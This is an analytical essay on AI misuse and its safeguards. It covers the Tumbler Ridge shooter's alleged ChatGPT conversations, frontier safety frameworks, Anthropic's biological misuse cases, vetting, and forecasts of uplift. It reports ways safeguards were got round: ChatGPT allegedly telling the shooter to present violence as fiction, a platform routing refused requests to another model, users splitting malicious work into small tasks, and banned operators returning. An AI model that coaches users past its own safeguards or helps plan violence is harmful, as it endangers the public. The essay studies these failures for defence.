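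Most of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the journalist Mark Follman, who first published his findings in the American magazine Mother Jones. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises them. ChatGPT allegedly described vividly how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction so that its safeguards would let them through. Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) reports that ChatGPT told the shooter, "You can still be twisted", and advised being clever about it.

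According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, an amended lawsuit against OpenAI claims that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine, the part of a gun that holds its ammunition. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a media report from November with similar allegations about weapon accessories.

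These claims need some caution because Follman's article does not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press points out, and people suing a company tend to choose the most damaging passages. The lawsuit and the articles may also draw on the same chat logs, in which case they do not confirm each other. OpenAI could clear up much of this by answering questions, but Follman was still waiting for answers in late September, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

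If true, the allegation about the magazine is the clearest claim of practical help in either case. A larger magazine lets someone fire more shots before reloading, so it could increase the number of victims. But ChatGPT's help would count as uplift only if it went beyond what the shooter could have found in online guides and the shooter made a magazine that worked. Even then, it would have worsened an attack the shooter could already carry out, since someone with a gun does not need a special magazine.

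The shooter also does not meet a strict definition of an untracked actor, because OpenAI had a reason to be concerned. That warning stayed inside the company, whereas in the Southport case public agencies already had the warning.

### Means and encouragement

The two cases raise the questions of whether AI gave the attacker better means, such as a weapon or a plan, and whether it encouraged the person to attack at all. Public debate often conflates these questions. Researchers' measurements of uplift cover only the first.

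In Murray and colleagues' risk formula, giving attackers better means increases their chance of success and the damage they do. Encouragement increases the number of attackers by leading people who might only have fantasised about an attack to carry one out, an effect that controlled trials cannot detect.

For simple attacks, encouragement could matter more than practical help. If people who attempt a certain kind of attack already succeed 60 per cent of the time, perfect advice could make successful attacks at most 1.7 times as common. Doubling the number of people willing to try would double the number of successful attacks, even if nobody became more skilled. Practical help would matter far more for a biological attack, which almost nobody could complete without it.

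Court evidence shows that a chatbot can be involved in someone's plans without supplying any means of attack. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. He didn't need AI to use a crossbow, so if the chatbot contributed anything, it strengthened his resolve.

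It is difficult to show that a chatbot contributed to an attack. A person who already wants to kill may seek out violent conversations, which would then be a symptom of that desire rather than its cause. CSIS warns that most isolated people never become terrorists and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself. If the Tumbler Ridge logs are accurate, a chatbot went along with violent fantasies, but the logs are not evidence of what the shooter would have done without it.

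In another case, in April 2025, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter in Vienna on suspicion of planning attacks on the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about making and storing explosives. The logs look alarming whether or not he would have gone on to attack anyone.

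### Who is likely to attack, and who can see them

According to CSIS, the most persistent threat in the United States often comes from radicalised individuals and small cells rather than disciplined organisations. Many of them belong to no formal group but are in close touch with others online. MI5's shift towards individuals and small groups reflects a similar judgement in Britain.

The FBI has also begun using the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and want it to collapse. Political groups usually have supporters they do not want to harm or alienate. Nihilists have no such supporters, and cults such as Aum Shinrikyo had few. CSIS therefore considers nihilists more likely than conventional terrorists to want mass casualties. Nihilists may also be harder to place in programmes built around ideology, the gap that the Southport case exposed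 in Britain.

Police in Europe and North America are now more likely to face a lone attacker than a group, and the old methods of monitoring work worst on lone attackers. This judgement covers only the likelihood of attack in Western countries. Groups are no less dangerous overall, and few lone attackers will ever cause nearly as many deaths as the Boko Haram conflict.

Juelich could study Boko Haram's use of AI only because 27 people who had left the group were willing to describe it. A person who plans alone has no former comrades to interview and no calls to intercept. Questions that such a person might once have asked an online recruiter now go to a company's chatbot. Friends, relatives or shop staff may notice something, but the fullest account of the plan may be in the chatbot conversation.

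The lone attacker is therefore most visible to the AI provider, while groups can partly hide. Contacts outside Nigeria helped Boko Haram's AI teams manage accounts and subscriptions, so a provider might have seen a paying customer in another country. DW reports that extremists also share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, which would mix several people's questions in one account.

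Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each have part of the evidence but no safe way to combine it. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could put their evidence together. The centre would help most with known organisations, because the government may have no information to match to the account of someone with no record.

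### Reporting users to the police

Many people discuss violence with chatbots and very few of them attack anyone, which makes it hard for a company to decide whom to report, even if reporting a user who talks about mass murder seems obviously right after Tumbler Ridge. Novelists, gamers, researchers and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on all produce conversations that look bad out of context. If ChatGPT did tell the Tumbler Ridge shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction, the advice would also have made the shooter look more like a writer to anyone reviewing the account.

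In a hypothetical example, a provider has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attempt a serious attack in the coming year. Its automatic filter catches 40 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. The filter is very accurate, but it still flags 50,000 innocent people. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations, dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms and keep 36 of the 40 real cases.

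| Reviewers' policy | Future attackers reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: pass on 1% of false alarms | 36 | 500 | About 1 in 15 |
| Cautious: pass on 10% of false alarms | 38 | 5,000 | About 1 in 130 |

A police service could probably handle the strict policy's 536 reports. But after a missed attack, reviewers will feel pressure to pass on anything doubtful. In this example, the more cautious policy finds two more attackers but also reports another 4,500 innocent people to the police. Investigators would have less time for each case and could miss some of the attackers the strict policy had already found.

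Under both policies, users lose privacy before the company reports anyone, because its staff read the conversations of about 50,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Some of those conversations would be as personal as a medical record. Users who know this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to get help. For people the company does report, a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous.

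CSIS raises related concerns about governments' own use of AI to identify terrorists. Predictive systems estimate probabilities, so a high score does not mean that someone will commit violence. Officials may still defer to the score when the evidence behind it is weak. An officer could also defer to a report from a well-known AI company, assuming that the company knows more than it does.

A company can also offer a user support instead of ignoring them or calling the police. Broekaert and Clarke report that in April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a service for OpenAI that would offer support, from people and from chatbots, to users who show signs of radicalisation. An offer of support does much less harm to an innocent user than a police visit, so the company can make it on weaker evidence. It would do little to stop someone who has already decided to attack and is asking about weapons.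 Such users are the strongest candidates for referral to the police, especially if they return after a ban.

Any reporting policy will also push some people towards open models that they can run on their own computers. One Islamic State supporter recommended such models in a chatroom because OpenAI and other companies "may report you to the feds". Open models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, but the questions Livelsberger asked did not require a very capable model. Reporting will therefore work best against attackers who are impulsive or careless, or who do not think they have anything to hide.

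## Whom the safeguards were designed to stop, and who used the models

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how capable a model can become before it needs extra protection. The thresholds for biological weapons also describe the person the company is worried about, usually someone with a little scientific training who wants to make a weapon that already exists. This description shapes what the company builds its filters to detect. But the biological cases that Anthropic published in 2026 involve working scientists with laboratories and research grants.

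### The current thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting any of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

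OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novice" actors meaningfully more help with creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this could mean enabling every novice or only one in 10,000. The number matters because about one novice in fifteen in the Active Site trial completed the core laboratory tasks without any AI.

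Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses on "low to medium resourced actors", who Google thinks would gain the most from AI in this area. In the attack-chain example, that matches the relative uplift, but the organisation gained slightly more than anyone else in absolute terms.

The thresholds for computer attacks describe what the model can do more than who the attacker is. OpenAI's High level covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. Google refers to high-impact attacks without specifying the attacker, and Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include computer attacks.

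OpenAI rated its earlier models no higher than High. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first model at the next level, Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the user's skill hardly matters. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then, so the definitions of High and Critical may soon change.

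The companies have considered skilled attackers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors. Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, according to its own history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). But it built its current biological filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

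### Conventional weapons and terrorism

Safeguards are weaker for guns and ordinary bombs mainly because the frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none treats terrorism as a distinct risk. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. All three companies ban terrorist use of their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tested recent models for extremism, but their published results don't define the term. Heath is a tester for Anthropic and OpenAI and runs a start-up in the field, so he could benefit from the extra testing he recommends, though anyone can check his reading of the frameworks.

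Dangerous requests about conventional weapons are also hard to tell from ordinary ones. Another user in Anthropic's September report, a procurement manager in Moscow, had Claude look up suppliers and draft requests for prices. The goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers, but each task looked like routine office work. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but gives no figures on how well they work.

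Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks the companies have neglected the more likely danger of attacks with guns and explosives. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with these weapons, he writes in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing, by his count, killed five, a difference he attributes largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. AI could help attackers with all three. But he also says the Oklahoma City attackers had learned from military training, which a chatbot cannot fully replace.

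Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether the companies' priorities are wrong. Suppose that terrorists kill 5,000 people a year with conventional weapons and that AI would raise this by 10 per cent, or 500 deaths a year. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 10 million people would have the same expected annual toll if its chance of happening each year were 1 in 20,000. Putting pandemics first can therefore make sense even if one is very unlikely. That doesn't justify neglecting the 500 deaths from conventional weapons, especially if a fairly cheap filter could prevent some of them.

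Heath counts two public tests of AI misuse that focused on terrorism before July 2026, when Tech Against Terrorism announced a benchmark. One, from West Point in 2024, tried 2,250 requests on five AI platforms, and the other used 3,840 prompts. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both, although the models tested are now old.

The gap extends beyond terrorism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated the written commitments of 12 companies, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. A company that tests only for dangers it has already listed may also miss attackers the list doesn't cover.

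### Five biological cases

The users in Anthropic's five biological cases were all working scientists, several of them in state-linked programmes. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries to protect them, so outside experts cannot check its reading of the research.

| Research | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
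| Changes that could help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread or escape immunity | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to weaker models | Study planning, data analysis and editing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Let it through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
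| A catalogue of animal venoms and software for optimising them | Largely let it through, by design | Help building both |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely let it through, by design | Help with several projects and their progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic investigated because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The developer had set up the platform to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The block therefore kept Claude out of the most sensitive work, but another model may have helped with it.

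Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, so Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. These documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of biological function, whereas the application had described a gain. The scientists may have changed their plans, or they may have changed only how they described them.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimates the uplift in only this one of the five cases, and calls it limited and mainly clerical. That seems to slightly understate Claude's role, because it also helped to design the study and decide which experiments to prioritise. But the researcher seems to have had a credible institutional affiliation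 and probably had access to the virus already, and neither model could do expert-level biology, so the uplift may well have been small.

Restricting people to weak models works only as long as those models stay weak. The researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. A future replacement could be much more capable, in which case Anthropic would have to put the stronger filters on its cheapest models too.

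Opus 5, a stronger model, wrote the main hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and fallback strategies for the orthopoxvirus grant application. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although knowing which genes defeat the immune system could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't estimate the uplift. Writing a full grant application in an hour is very fast, but the laboratory work would still take as long as before.

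In the last two cases, the researchers said they were largely looking for medicines, such as painkillers. The venom catalogue also covered compounds that can paralyse. Anthropic let most of this through because its classifier is for known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these compounds were new and cannot spread from person to person. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, which could be concealment or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

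Even an honest answer about the purpose of the research might not reveal whether it serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist in a supported country could have done the same work without breaking that rule. A 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not report a similar sweep of users elsewhere, so its findings do not show how often trained people in other countries do equally risky work.

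The cases suggest that scientists in state-linked programmes want American models enough to get around the restrictions, and that a filter meant to stop novices lets much of their work through. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

### Verified access for trusted users

Anthropic concludes from these cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company would check a person's identity, institution and reasons for needing the model, and then relax the filters for that person. Anthropic's current policy allows such exemptions. In 2024 the company planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work.

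The venom and toxin cases are good evidence that a filter that checks only text cannot reliably tell work on a future drug from work on a future weapon. They are weaker evidence that a trusted-user programme would solve the problem, because Anthropic's report gives no results from one, such as how many applicants were rejected or whether any approved user later misused a model.

Vetting might not have stopped these scientists either. They had real expertise and plausible projects, and some would probably have passed if they had worked in a supported country. Anterola and colleagues guessed that vetting customers would keep out amateur hackers more reliably than it would keep out states. A laboratory insider with a grievance would also look like a suitable applicant. To catch such people, a company would have to review each applicant's project and keep checking how they used the model after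 approving them.

Exemptions may mainly benefit honest researchers. If a vaccine laboratory can get one, the company can use stricter filters for everyone else without stopping the laboratory's work. But the filters will still block some honest people, particularly independent scientists and those at small institutions that cannot easily prove what they do. If 5 of the 35 research efforts in Anthropic's sweep were worrying, refusing everyone at the institutions behind the 35 would also block 30 ordinary projects.

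Refusing honest researchers can also weaken security. The developer of the chikungunya platform treated Claude's refusals as a problem for customers and built a way around them. The more ordinary scientists a company turns away, the more customers such platforms have, and the easier it is for someone dangerous to hide among them.

The case for early access is stronger in computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes giving defenders advanced AI before equally capable attack tools become widely available. If defenders find a flaw first, the software's maker can fix it for everyone, and an attacker who later gets the same model will find less to exploit. The fixes help only if organisations install them, and Verizon found that the typical organisation was taking longer to do so.

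### Behaviour instead of identity or skill

Vetting relies on identity, which people can fake or borrow. A provider can also look at what an account does over time. Guru and colleagues thought that how a user organised AI agents was a better sign of danger than the user's skill.

Several of Anthropic's newer cases support looking beyond single messages. One Iranian user was building software to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less effective once the user divided the work into smaller tasks. In another case, a company ran more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps. Its instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception was not visible within any single conversation.

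This approach is likely to work better for hacking than for biology. An agent that attacks dozens of networks in a day leaves an unusual pattern, whereas a scientist planning a dangerous experiment reads papers, analyses data and drafts applications like any other scientist. In the biological cases, the suspicious behaviour was mostly concealment, such as hiding a location or using a throwaway email address. But people in countries without access to Claude may hide their location for harmless reasons.

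Monitoring behaviour also requires records. Some business customers use services that keep no copy of their conversations, and the scientists on the chikungunya platform kept accessing Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic therefore wants to retain some data from anyone who uses its most advanced biological capabilities. A drug company might reasonably object to another company storing details of an unpublished compound.

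OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also combines monitoring with filters that block requests. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

### Intelligence shared between companies and governments

The chikungunya platform sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse, so no single provider saw all of the platform's activity. The dating company used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. In both cases, Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found.

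Heath proposes a permanent system for sharing such information about terrorists. Companies and governments would send in what they know, and analysts would check it and share the results with everyone who could use them. He suggests building it within the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that already runs a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist material. That database helps a platform recognise a known video but would not help an AI company recognise a new conversation about planning an attack, so the new system would also cover patterns of misuse.

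Governments would also have to share more of what they know. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, research centres have recommended sharing national security intelligence with AI developers, and it is time to build the structures for doing so. An intelligence service might know that a civilian-sounding institute does military research, which would help a company assess the institute's grant application.

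There is better evidence that companies need this information than that sharing it stops people. Anthropic gave its findings on the chikungunya platform to other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Like the centre that Hersman proposed, sharing would also rarely help with a first-time attacker, unless a company's own monitoring leads to a police referral.

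Brobst would go further and have companies help law enforcement identify accounts used for illicit activities, even if the conversations do not break the companies' rules. That might reveal a plot earlier, but it would also give police access to many more conversations by people who have done nothing wrong.

### Banned users and downloadable models

The chikungunya operator's return was not unusual for a well-organised user. Anthropic reports that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly switched to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. Such users still lose time and money when they are banned. A ban may stop someone with only one account and no technical help, but it is much less useful against an organisation that prepares for bans.

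Alibaba's purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Alibaba campaign. It says its research shows that a copied model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the answers concern those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has both a commercial and a safety reason to stress this danger.

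In one of these campaigns, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker protection. As with the scientists' platform, safeguards that worked on one model led the user to switch to another.

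People who download a model and run it on their own computers avoid provider monitoring. Restricting a closed model therefore keeps an ability from them only until a downloadable model has it too.

How long other models take to catch up with the best ones can vary with the task. In Anthropic's drone simulation, for example, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best Claude models. A delay of even a few months could give software makers time to fix many flaws, but it would be very little time to improve defences against a pandemic.

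Hosting companies could monitor some users of downloadable models, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people rent access to them. OpenAI wants governments to require hosting companies, as well as AI developers, to secure the systems they control. That requirement would not affect groups with their own hardware, or people whose questions are simple enough for a small model they can run themselves.

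Downloadable models may also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. When Google decides whether a release is safe, it can consider whether an equally capable public model has weaker protection, because its own model would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least protected model sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic, which has a related problem, now separates the protections it plans to provide whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

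## Forecasts and official estimates compared with what happened

Most predictions about AI misuse are hard to check, because they are vague or concern disasters that have not occurred. Predictions about the Active Site laboratory trial are a rare exception. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people what the trial would find.

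### Predictions of the laboratory trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Each predicted the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks with and without AI.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied gain in points | Implied ratio |
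|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

All three groups' medians were too high, but for different reasons. The virologists mainly overestimated the novices, perhaps because people who have used a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected 30 per cent of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the real figure, and expected AI to add relatively little. The superforecasters were nearly right about unaided novices but wrongly expected AI to double their success rate. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

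The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, so it does not refute any of the implied ratios. It is evidence against the implied percentage-point gains, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference had an upper limit of 7 points. Forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed with AI. They may also have overestimated AI's relative uplift, but this is less certain.

The forecasters had reason to expect more, since OpenAI's o3 had, according to METR, outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Hong and colleagues knew the tasks better than the forecasters did, but the success rates they had planned for were even further from the actual results than the median forecast was.

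The groups of superforecasters and virologists were small, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that superforecasters understand biology better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger comparison of superforecasters and experts, who made predictions in 2022 about long-term dangers such as pandemics and AI. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

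### Revised estimates of biological risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

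That change is modest after such a large surprise, but it makes sense if respondents thought that novices accounted for only part of the risk. The definition of an outbreak also included laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people and states, none of which depend on how well novices follow a chatbot's advice.

Respondents' other answers give a rough idea of how large they thought the novices' part was. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a later trial found 25 per cent of novices succeeding with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median risk estimate then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Suppose that the total risk is the sum of *n*, which rises in proportion to the success rate of novices with AI, and *r*, which does not depend on novices at all:

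n + r = 0.3

5n + r = 0.7

Solving these gives n = 0.1 and r = 0.2, so novices would account for about a third of the risk. With these values, the risk would be 1.2 per cent if half of all novices succeeded, compared with the respondents' median of 1.3 per cent for that case. The respondents disagreed widely, so this calculation with medians only shows that their answers are consistent with one another. Still, it suggests the typical respondent was more worried about accidents, trained people and states than about novices.

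The respondents may have given too much weight to one trial. Their earlier forecasts had just proved badly wrong, yet they agreed closely on what a repeat with 2026 models would find. Their median forecast was a 7 per cent success rate for novices with AI, and half of the answers lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent. The trial could not have measured differences that small, because in a group of 77 only five successes would give a result in that range. For 2030 the median was 11 per cent, which implies slow progress from a technology that had already advanced faster than many forecasters expected.

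### The opposite error on a written test

One of those forecasts came from an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of them did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that o3 had already done so in April 2025.

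The experts in that survey had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, and said it would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI reached this level. AI had reached it by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. The respondents and the definition of an outbreak were slightly different, so this is not a strict comparison. It still suggests that people overstate how much a test result will change their minds, or that the respondents had come to doubt, with good reason given the laboratory trial, how well written tests measure real danger.

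In the surveys, experts underestimated how soon AI would have the relevant knowledge, and then overestimated how many novices could use it at a laboratory bench. Novices did much better when the whole task was on a computer, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on several tests.

### British forecasts about unskilled hackers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published the most useful official forecasts about computer attacks. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, predicted how much AI would help states, organised criminals and less-skilled attackers over the following two years, with separate predictions for each group at each stage of an attack. Its predictions for less-skilled attackers can be compared with the evidence in earlier sections.

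| Stage of attack | Predicted help for less-skilled attackers | Evidence by late 2026 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Uplift | One group's agents tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks | About right |
| Phishing and passwords | Significant uplift, from a low base | Phishing began 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier | Possibly too high |
| Malware and exploits | Moderate uplift, from a low base | Agents wrote attack code for people who apparently could not | Too low |
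| Moving through a network | No uplift | In a trial, 13 of 20 people with AI and 3 of 20 without found weaknesses in the internal network | Too low |
| Stealing data | Uplift | One person took records from several Mexican agencies | About right |

Any such scoring is approximate, because the NCSC did not attach numbers to words such as "moderate" and the participants in the hacking trial had some experience. More importantly, the forecast covered only the two years to January 2026, and most of the evidence in the table is newer. The break-ins in Mexico started only in the last weeks of that period. For most of the two years, the NCSC was probably right that unskilled attackers got little help from AI once they were inside a network, but the same judgement would have been badly wrong in 2026.

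The NCSC's reasoning proved less accurate than its conclusions. In 2024 it thought that advanced attacks would depend on good training data, expertise and money. It wrote that AI could produce malware that evaded security filters only if it was trained on high-quality exploit data, which a few states might have. Two years later, the Russian operator GTG-20006 was using an ordinary commercial model to rebuild detected malware. The NCSC had partly allowed for this, giving a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread. It also assumed that there would be no major breakthrough.

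Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* offers an explanation for this kind of mistake. It distinguishes skill, which is understanding how an attack works, from ability, which is being able to carry one out. Long before AI, people gained the ability without the skill when experts' tools spread to "script kiddies", who could run them without understanding them. A forecaster who asks how much an unskilled person can learn from AI will underestimate the danger if that person can have an agent do the work.

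In the next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC correctly predicted that the most important development would be AI that finds and exploits software flaws. It also expected AI to help novices, mainly because skilled criminals would sell them AI tools as a service.

Novices did gain, but they often had a simpler route. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. Criminal sellers do not always deliver what they offer. Anthropic found one group, GTG-50021, that offered discounted access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the login details of anyone who signed up.

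The riskiest prediction in the 2025 forecast was that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. British intelligence assessments use such words for set ranges of probability, and "unlikely" means roughly a 25 to 35 per cent chance, so one such attack before 2027 would not prove that the agency had judged badly. It would be stronger evidence of bad judgement if something the agency called "almost certain", which means at least 95 per cent, failed to happen.

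The prediction about capability already looks too low. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by the start of December 2026, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. One model broke in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. An advanced attack on that network evidently did not require a skilled person.

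Real attacks are harder to classify. Some of the operations that Anthropic stopped in 2026 ran for hours or days with very little supervision, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases, so more automated attacks are not necessarily more harmful. If "end-to-end" is defined strictly, the NCSC could still turn out to be right about how attackers operate, even though it underestimated AI's capabilities.

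### Attacks and exploited flaws

Both forecasts also said that AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks. The agency's own annual counts do not show this.

| Year to August | Incidents that needed the NCSC's help | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

The 2026 figures come from The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026), and the earlier ones from the agency's previous annual reviews. Reports from victims and others also fell slightly, from 1,957 in the first of these years to 1,831 in the last. The steep rise and fall in nationally significant incidents could partly reflect how the agency classified them.

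These numbers are better evidence about serious attacks than about attacks by novices. A small online shop that loses its customer data may never contact the NCSC, and such shops were the main targets of the largest agent campaign described earlier. Attacks could also have fallen further without AI, since defences change too. But if AI had already caused a large increase in damaging attacks on important British organisations, it should have appeared in these numbers.

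Most of the serious incidents still seem to involve attackers who were already known. RUSI puts the number of infrastructure attacks at more than 200 in the year to May 2026, and the NCSC links three quarters of them to states. That would be at least 150 incidents, or over 40 per cent of everything the agency helped with in the year to August. However, this reasoning could be circular. If analysts attribute an attack to a state partly because it is skilled, they could mistake an individual with a good AI agent for a foreign intelligence service.

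In late September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The same was true in early November, when the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

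Those statements can all be true if existing attackers are switching to AI. Organisations also take time to discover and report a break-in. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) reports that New Zealand had its busiest quarter for two years between July and September, with a sharp rise in both incidents and losses. The rise alone does not show that AI was responsible.

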